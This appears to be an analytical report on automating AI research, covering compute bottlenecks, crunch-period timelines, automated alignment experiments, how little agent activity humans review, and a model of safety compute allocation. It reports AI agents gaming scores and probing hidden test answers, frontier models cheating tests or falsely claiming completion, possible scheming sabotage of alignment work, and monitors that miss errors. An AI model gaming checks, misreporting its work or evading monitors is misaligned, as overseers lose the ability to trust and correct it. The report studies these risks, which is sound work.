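Compute is the most serious candidate for a limit on how much AI could speed up its own development. Research ideas have to be tested by experiment, and a million AIs doing research on one lab's chips would spend much of their time waiting to run theirs. On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much weaker if results from small experiments hold at large scale. Nobody outside the labs has enough data to tell which is true.

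Tom Davidson of Forethought, a co-author of the paper, examined the same loop after reading METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he reasons that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while compute growth did not accelerate. This counts against the strongest version of the bottleneck view, which holds that extra labour achieves little unless compute growth also accelerates. A bottleneck could still appear later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip. Davidson thinks an explosion "could go either way", but he is much more confident that full automation of AI research is closer than he used to believe.

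He adds that progress would be two or three times as fast after full automation even if it never accelerated further, and he thinks that is already more than people can handle. This may be the more useful estimate for planning because it doesn't assume that r stays above 1.

The largest training runs can also take three months or more, and extra researchers do not shorten a run that has already started. Labs can partly avoid the delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result, but this is much harder in biology, where a test may need a laboratory.

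Pistillo and colleagues, at the evaluator Apollo Research, divide the handover of research to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. AI now does nearly all of the work and is taking over the review, with people looking at less than 0.01% of agents' activity. Decision-making has changed least, as people still set the broad direction of research and approve costly training runs and releases.

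This limit lasts only as long as labs choose to keep it. Once AI has sped up everything around a decision, the person making it becomes the slowest part of the process, and a lab with close rivals has a strong reason to remove that person. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little of importance except choose the direction. Keeping people in the process puts a lab at a growing disadvantage, so it may stop doing so, whereas a shortage of chips would slow the lab whatever it chose.

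### How long the period might last

Forecasters usually predict milestones rather than the crunch period itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier, and by November Davidson was describing himself as less bullish than the group about an intelligence explosion.

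Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by a different method, citing tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier labs expect to remove people from the research process entirely in 2027 or 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's assessment to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI capable of fully designing its successors may be less than a year away.

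FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the timeline for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. In support, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the remaining difficulty was "actually making it work". FutureSearch wrote this in October 2025, before AI led any substantial part of Anthropic's research. The events of 2026 favour the faster forecasts but don't refute the slower one, because models could keep improving quickly at checkable tasks and still lack the judgement to replace researchers.

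These dates suggest the crunch period could last just under three years. This assumes that it began in August 2026, when Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research, that AI automates the rest by mid-2028, and that systems able to take over the world follow 12 months later, a gap Cotra thinks is possible. The period would be longer if AI automates coding well before the rest of research. Mowshowitz's extrapolation would shorten it to about two years, while FutureSearch's multiplier could extend it to most of a decade. Pauses could also lengthen it if labs keep to them.

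A large part of the progress would probably come in the last months, so the time remaining is a poor guide to how much opportunity is left.

### What a delay costs when progress is faster

If progress runs at m times its old pace, a delay of d months spans as much progress as m × d months did before. At four times the old pace, an organisation that takes four months to hire someone will see 16 months' worth of progress before that person starts. A six-month grant round spans 24 months' worth, so when the money arrives, the applicant's proposal is for models that are two years out of date by the old pace.

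| Delay | At 2 times the old pace | At 4 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month training run | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Four-month hiring round | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| Six-month grant round | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

If METR is right, the first column of results is close to the present situation at Anthropic. METR published its own assessment twelve weeks after its staff started work. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be nearly six months of progress. Similarly, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of a six-month grant round has a horizon about three times as long as the best model at the start.

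These figures measure how far models advance during a delay, but a project can remain useful if its subject changes slowly. A study of one model's faults may be obsolete before it begins, whereas a new data centre or a trained researcher will still be useful. The pace may also change during the delay. If it rose steadily from two to six times the old pace over a six-month grant round, the round would still span 24 months of progress at the old pace, with a little over two months of that progress in the first month and nearly six in the last.

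## Does automated research speed up alignment as much as capabilities?

Automated research probably speeds up alignment less than capabilities, but nobody has measured the difference. In 2026, AI agents outdid human researchers on several alignment problems whose answers a computer could score. They were worse than people at judging which safety projects are worth doing, and nobody has shown that agents can tell whether a more capable model is safe.

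### The plan for automating alignment

The usual plan goes in rounds, with each generation of AI helping people to align the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a version of it before criticising it. They work at UK AISI, and their version has roughly these steps:

1. People build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and attacking models to find their weaknesses. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
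2. The agents and human researchers study the next, more capable model. They combine their results into a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough to use.
3. If the safety case is good enough, the lab puts the new model to work, and one of its jobs is to help with the safety case for its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research in each round. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, the agents take over the main responsibility for it.

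In the early rounds, people still choose the research directions and write the safety case. Later, agents propose new methods, invent the measures of success and draft the safety case, while human researchers read the results much as a funding body reads the results of a grant. The plan depends on the first agents being trustworthy and on each new model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that the existing agents can align it.

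In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wrote that using AI for safety work "should be a priority today already". He distinguished pipeline automation, in which AI runs a process that people have designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and building evaluations suit pipeline automation because they have clear goals and quick feedback, and such pipelines can make models safer straight away. Threat modelling (working out how an AI might cause harm) is much harder to automate. Hobbhahn was more doubtful about research automation, but within a year agents were doing it, at least on problems where results can be scored.

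Joe Carlsmith focuses on the order in which alignment research is automated. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that some of this research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Work with a numerical score to improve is the easiest, followed by ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people mostly have to judge the arguments by thinking them through. He would begin with work that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to automate the rest safely. He also warns that scheming AIs could undermine alignment research in particular, since they would have a motive to make it fail. On his view, a lab therefore needs a way to check the work without trusting the agents, and good evidence that they are not scheming before it gives them work that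 nobody can check.

The possible gains are large. The essay *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. On assumptions he called quite optimistic, AIs might make research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. He expected to lose about half the benefit to integration delays, safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. That would still leave about six extra years' worth of work from two calendar years, well short of the 25-year chains of conceptual work in Soares's example.

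### How careful research could produce a false safety case

The plan could fail because the first agents are scheming and sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case the lab would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even with honest agents that produce plenty of results, a lab could end up with a convincing safety case for a model that is in fact dangerous.

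The argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has an answer that experts can check and agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, though some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, and the history of science has many of these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas, but a lab that wrongly declares a dangerous model safe may not get a second attempt.

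Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know what a model would do in situations where it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely put it in those situations. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how well the proxy predicts the behavior they care about. This is already a problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus".

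Even if every paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents have written ten papers, each testing whether the next model is scheming. A paper always gives a reassuring result if the model is honest, and gives one half the time if the model is scheming. Someone who starts at even odds and treats ten reassuring papers as independent will put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would make them reassuring whatever the model was like, the probability is about 9%, and ten more papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

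Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why automation would make errors harder to find, besides the optimisation pressure and shared weights discussed earlier. They accept that human researchers share assumptions too. But agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have less time for each paper. Agents may also make errors that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In later rounds, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, or design a flawed measure of alignment that hundreds of other agents then spend time improving.

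Frontier models from spring 2026 already misreported their work in ways that were fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

There are two main ideas for training agents to do better on fuzzy tasks. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder tasks. But nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder tasks. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Some of these smaller judgements will still be matters of opinion, and someone has to combine them without making the mistake in the ten-paper example. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing both ideas on finished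 research projects, where people know the right answer and the model doesn't.

Their argument shows how the plan could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. It also applies much more to the final judgement that a model is safe than to the individual experiments behind that judgement.

### Alignment problems with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues directly tested AI agents on a problem with a measurable score. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak teacher's performance (0) and the performance the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers (1).

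Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem in parallel, and could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. Within five days, or 800 combined hours of work, they had reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

People contributed somewhat more to this project than Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests when it describes setting the direction as the only meaningful thing they did. They chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score, and worked hard to remove shortcuts that the agents might exploit. They also gave each agent a different line of research to start from. When the agents chose for themselves, most of them converged on a few ideas and the group made slower progress. The comparison with the human score also favors the agents, because they could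 invent new methods and submit as many answers as they liked.

The agents found shortcuts anyway. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On the coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which let them ignore the weak teacher. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others.

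A score makes tricks like these easier to catch, because people can try the winning method on new data. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another good one worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Despite the near-perfect score on two small models, one of the top methods gained only half a point when the team adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, on Anthropic's own training systems. That gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set the method up badly and that the idea could still work.

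The August experiment on ten alignment failures, described earlier, used a better design. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents and used a separate model to check their code for cheating. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models, using one chip for about 30 minutes per method. On the seven failures for which people had also submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

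However, the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the agents had more chances to get lucky. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between humans and agents. They also started some agents from a human idea, but this made no difference. Human direction had helped a good deal in the April experiment, though, so it isn't clear how much of it agents need.

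The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of the 39 was a winner. Most of these agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. When scoring the methods, Chen and colleagues rejected any that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but they used too few test questions to be sure of a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The automatic check let these methods through, although the drops appear in the published results.

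One part of the study comes close to a single round of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had received little alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% score is impressive for a solution that used only about 2,400 training examples. But the audit covered ten known kinds of failure, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

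As Chen and colleagues argue, the objection about fuzzy tasks is much weaker when a problem has a good score, though it still applies to choosing the score. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. Agents have nothing to work towards if a kind of failure is new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test takes days too. Chen and colleagues expect this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

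### Can agents tell which research is worth doing?

Researchers use "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two of these skills. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and gave each AI model 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI research, to get the best score it could. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate agent wrote and ran the code every time, so a model could not do well just by programming well.

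Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same rules, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Multipliers for the best models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

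Models are getting quicker at finding good solutions, but their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have improved far more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a strictly new idea, meaning one with a component not already in the research literature. Nor did any of the human submissions, so 40 hours may be too short to produce one.

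Some of the models' habits would be a problem in safety research. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance between runs and ignored smaller improvements. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

TasteVal can't compare alignment with capabilities directly. One of its tasks involves protecting models against adversarial prompts, but most are closer to ordinary model development, and all have a fast, reliable score. In a more informative follow-up experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so models had to judge their own progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

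If the effect is real, and if alignment research resembles the version with the hidden score, then agents are about half as useful for alignment as for work with a clear target. At the current rate of improvement, that puts alignment only about three months behind. The comparison may understate alignment's disadvantage, because these tasks had a right answer, even if the models couldn't see it. It may also overstate the disadvantage, because plenty of capabilities research has no clear score either.

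Agents do worse at judging which project to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced safety researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed on 77%. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better than chance.

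There were only 92 pairs, so each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points. People also found the task hard, and the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and had given clearly different scores. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did very little thinking and no web searches, which is hardly enough for either to form a considered view.

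AI agents' poor research taste may slow capabilities research too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in four fields, including code generation and automated research. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were fairly good at finding the directions a field was pursuing but worse at turning them into specific approaches. However, the test scores proposals by how well they match what people were going to do anyway, so a good idea that nobody else had thought of would score poorly.

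AI models' research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from its own research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the rise over five months is more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

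### What uneven automation would do

Under Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits how much a field speeds up, so a field speeds up less when AI takes over less of its work. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does its part of the work 20 times as fast as people in both fields. If it takes over 90% of capabilities work, that field runs about 6.9 times as fast. If it takes over 60% of alignment work, alignment runs about 2.3 times as fast. The table compares the two fields for slower and faster agents.

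| Speed-up on the automated part | Capabilities, 90% automated | Alignment, 60% automated | Capabilities speed-up divided by alignment speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Better agents widen the gap. In this example, once agents are 20 times as fast as people, further improvements do almost nothing for alignment, because people still do 40% of the work at the old speed. Only handing more of that work to agents, or finding more people to do it, would help much. If output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, a lab with 5% of its researchers on safety would have to raise that to about 13.5% to keep safety output growing as fast as capabilities output.

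Alignment could fall behind even if AI did 90% of the work in both fields. Suppose the agents again work 20 times as fast as people, but people also have to check the alignment results, which takes a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. The project then takes 0.1 (people's own work) + 0.045 (the agents' work) + 0.1 (checking) = 0.245 of the old time. Alignment research runs 4.1 times as fast as before, compared with 6.9 times for capabilities work that a benchmark can check automatically.

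Nobody knows how much of alignment or capabilities research AI could take over, or how much faster it would do that part. The best evidence for large speed-ups comes from parts of capabilities research. Before each release, Anthropic asks its new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. No similar figure exists for alignment as a whole. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) noted that it was unclear whether safety teams gained as much from AI as other teams did. It recommended that companies find out, most simply through staff surveys and tests of how well agents do each kind of research.

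Chan and colleagues suspect that safety is harder to speed up than capabilities, because AI systems that hide their misbehaviour can make it look as if safety is improving when it isn't. But alignment could benefit first if more of its research divides into short tasks, since agents can already do many tasks that take a few hours and still fail at ones that take months. The experiments in which each method needed only 30 minutes of training fit that pattern. Agents also leave detailed logs of what they did, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. Still, these advantages mostly help with experiments. They help much less with the final judgement about whether a model is safe, which a lab needs to finish a safety case.

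### How little of the agents' work people review

The logs help only if someone reads them. People now review a tiny fraction of what agents do inside the labs, according to estimates that Pistillo and colleagues derived from the companies' own reports. At OpenAI, monitoring systems passed on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 coding-agent sessions for further review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million.

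The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and they count dedicated safety reviews, not the times a researcher reads the results of an agent's experiment. A low rate of review needn't be dangerous if the monitors are good, since most transcripts contain nothing of interest. But reviewers mainly see what the monitors flag. If a monitor misses the same errors as the agent it monitors, which is quite possible when both are versions of Claude, a person may never see those errors.

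A serious incident would also overwhelm reviewers working at this rate. If it produced 5,000 flags, reading them all at 50 a week would take nearly two years. People could no doubt work faster in an emergency, but even a quick response can be slow compared with the speed at which AI agents act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but it then took two and a half hours to stop the run.

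People who do review an agent's work may be too ready to agree with it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. A lab could reserve every important safety decision for people and still have its agents make most of them in practice. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding deliberately flawed work and proposals to the agents' output and counting how many the human reviewers catch. Airport security and medical laboratories already have to run tests of this kind. AI companies have started running them on their automated monitors, but none has published one for its human reviewers.

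## How much compute goes to safety, and what would more buy?

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, which is the best public figure for a frontier lab. Nobody has measured what a larger share would achieve. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates that roughly tripling a lab's safety compute could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the lab did most of the extra work early. The 75% starting point is an assumption taken from a forecasting group's worked example.

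### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's 6% figure covers 13 to 20 July and was published in September with the automation index described earlier. When Anthropic counted only the research that AI carried out, safety's share of that compute was about 12%, IT之家 reports. Anthropic considers the 6% conservative. It excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so safety could make up a larger share of the company's effort than of its compute.

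OpenAI's figure, from August 2026, is the cost of a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost.

The Anthropic and OpenAI figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as large a share of its compute to safety. Anthropic's figure is the share of all its research compute that goes to safety research. OpenAI's is the compute used to run monitors, as a fraction of the compute used for the work they monitor. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on research and monitors a quarter of that work. The monitors then use 5 units, which is 4.8% of the new total of 105. If the lab monitored everything, the monitors would use 20 units out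 of 120, or 16.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert one figure into the other without knowing how much of its research the monitoring covers.

A single week of data can't show a trend either, partly because the safety share depends on what the rest of the lab is doing. Suppose safety teams use 60 of a lab's 1,000 units of research compute. If a training run that uses 400 units ends and those chips switch to serving customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, even though the safety teams still use 60 units.

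The records behind the 6% are also rough. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that week. Anthropic says in its registration statement, a filing for investors, that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Next year's figure could therefore differ simply because the labels improved.

### Which work counts as safety

Some projects help both safety and capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

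In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for rules that would limit how much compute a company uses for capabilities work. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies reframe projects to avoid the limit. They would rather label a harmless project "capabilities" than miss one that speeds up AI progress. The safest definition by that standard would cover everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information.

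This strict definition makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but it gives a low count of safety work. Suppose 6% of a lab's research compute goes to projects that only help safety, and another 10% to projects that help both safety and capabilities. The safety share is then 6% on the strict definition and 16% on a generous one. Both figures are accurate, though a regulator would want the lower one and a lab's press office the higher one. Anthropic, to its credit, used the strict definition, so its 6% probably understates how much of its compute helps safety in some way.

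### What published research can show

Before labs released compute figures, outsiders could only count publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The most recent were from 2025. Finke used a language model to classify each publication as safety or non-safety based on its title. The safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

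The data can't support that conclusion. One reader pointed out that the count had missed much of Anthropic's alignment research, which appears only on a separate website. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection is that labs rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, so most capabilities work isn't counted. Some of these errors lower the measured safety share and others raise it, so nobody can correct for them without the labs' internal records. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, which Finke considers its biggest fault.

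Counts like this can show which topics a lab is willing to publish on and whether it still shares its safety findings, which matters to outside researchers who want to build on the work. They do not measure effort.

### How Gan models a lab's compute

Gan divides a hypothetical lab's compute between capabilities work (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, the split is 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety therefore gets 5/55, or about 9%, of the lab's research compute, a somewhat higher share than Anthropic reported.

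The model covers the time from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

F is the capability of the lab's best model and rises from 0 to 1 over the period. K is the lab's total compute and doubles every six months. φ(F) is how good a model with capability F is at research, and it rises tenfold by the end. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute, and Gan sets it to one half.

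With that exponent, halving the capabilities share multiplies the lab's pace by the square root of one half, or about 0.71, so the lab loses only 29% of its speed. This is plausible if a lab with less compute drops its least promising experiments first. Because total compute keeps growing while the lab works more slowly, it finishes after 22.1 months, 4.1 months late. Without that growth, it would be 7.5 months late.

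The exponent is an assumption, but others have chosen a similar one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that equation, halving the compute for experiments reduces the pace of software progress to 73% of what it was. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this expansion, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. He sees this as a reason for rules that restrict research compute.

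Both equations may understate the effect of a compute cut once agents do most of the research, because the agents need compute too. In Greenblatt's equation, a fully automated lab would halve its pace if it halved both its experiment compute and its AI labour.

### What extra safety compute buys

Safety research in Gan's model builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard, the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard is

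[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h is the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability, since the model has repeated chances to escape control. The term k is the danger of training a more capable model, and this danger is the same however slowly the lab trains it. Knowledge reduces both terms, and a lab that keeps 5% of its compute on safety learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months.

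More safety compute speeds up the lab's learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that at the reference share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about 21%, and quadrupling it to 20% does so by 50%.

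Gan then asks how far the lab could cut the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would have received from the service over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows the results when all the extra compute comes from customers' share and capabilities work keeps its 50%.

| Policy | Safety share of all compute | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
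| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51.0% |

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy cuts it to 14%. This is a much smaller drop in percentage points, but the policy cuts the total hazard by just under half in both cases. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period, so halving H lowers a 75% risk to 50% and a 25% risk to about 13%.

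### Who should give up the compute

A lab can take compute for safety from customers or from capabilities work. If it takes the compute from customers, they get less service until the period ends, but every new model arrives on time. Taking it from capabilities work preserves service but delays every new model. The delay lets safety knowledge build up before the lab reaches each dangerous level, though the lab also spends longer at that level. On Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of safety compute cuts the hazard by 25% more when it comes from capabilities work than when it comes from customers.

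Each percentage point of compute that moves from capabilities to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities work will free up when the period ends. Gan therefore compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

Whether to take compute from customers or from capabilities work depends on how many of those chips could serve customers afterwards. If all of them could, customers would end up with 95% of the lab's compute, and delaying that would hurt them so much that it is better to take compute from them now. If none of them could, for instance because the hardware suited only training, customers would stay at 45% and a delay would hurt them little, so it would be better to slow capabilities work. The two sources are equally good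 if customers end up with 63.5%.

As customers lose more compute, each further unit becomes more valuable to them, so the compute for a large increase in safety work should come partly from capabilities work. The next table gives the lowest probabilities Gan found when all the freed chips can serve customers.

| Service that customers lose over the 18 months | Customers supply all the extra compute | Capabilities work can also supply some |
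|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

A lab that already puts more than 64% of its compute into capabilities should take compute for extra safety work from that share, whatever happens to the chips afterwards, because losing one percentage point slows it less. Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Anthropic also says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capabilities work to make room for extra safety work, since its customers already get less compute than they would buy. However, the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the true capabilities share could be below 64%. At OpenAI, research and development took about three quarters of compute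 spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so even that broader share fell from above 64% to below it in a year.

Another assumption could reverse the answer for any lab. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of its quantity, which is a choice about how to value service, not an estimate. The compute should come from capabilities work if extra service loses value faster than that, and from serving customers if it loses value more slowly.

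Slowing down also becomes the better choice when safety research depends less on compute. If nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, the chips for safety should come from capabilities work, no matter how many chips customers could use later. The evidence on automated alignment research suggests that human judgement is a serious bottleneck, at least for deciding whether a model is safe. If so, more time may help safety researchers more than extra chips would.

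### Why early spending wins

In the two-stage policy, the lab spends more than a quarter of its compute on safety until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then returns to 5%. Because progress accelerates in the model, reaching 30% takes about 12 of the 18 months on Gan's formula for the full-speed path. The lab passes the halfway point in month 15, and Gan places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of capability development, so most of the danger falls in the last three months.

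Safety knowledge gained early reduces all of the danger that follows, whereas knowledge gained in the final month reduces very little. Early safety work also takes less service away from customers, because each percentage point of the lab's compute provides less when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

Gan's "early" falls within the crunch period, because the model starts when AI has already automated coding. The result therefore need not contradict the view that alignment work is worth most late. The model does not compare the value of this work with that of the same work done in 2023. For a lab in the crunch period, the advice is to increase safety work as soon as coding is automated rather than wait for the most dangerous models.

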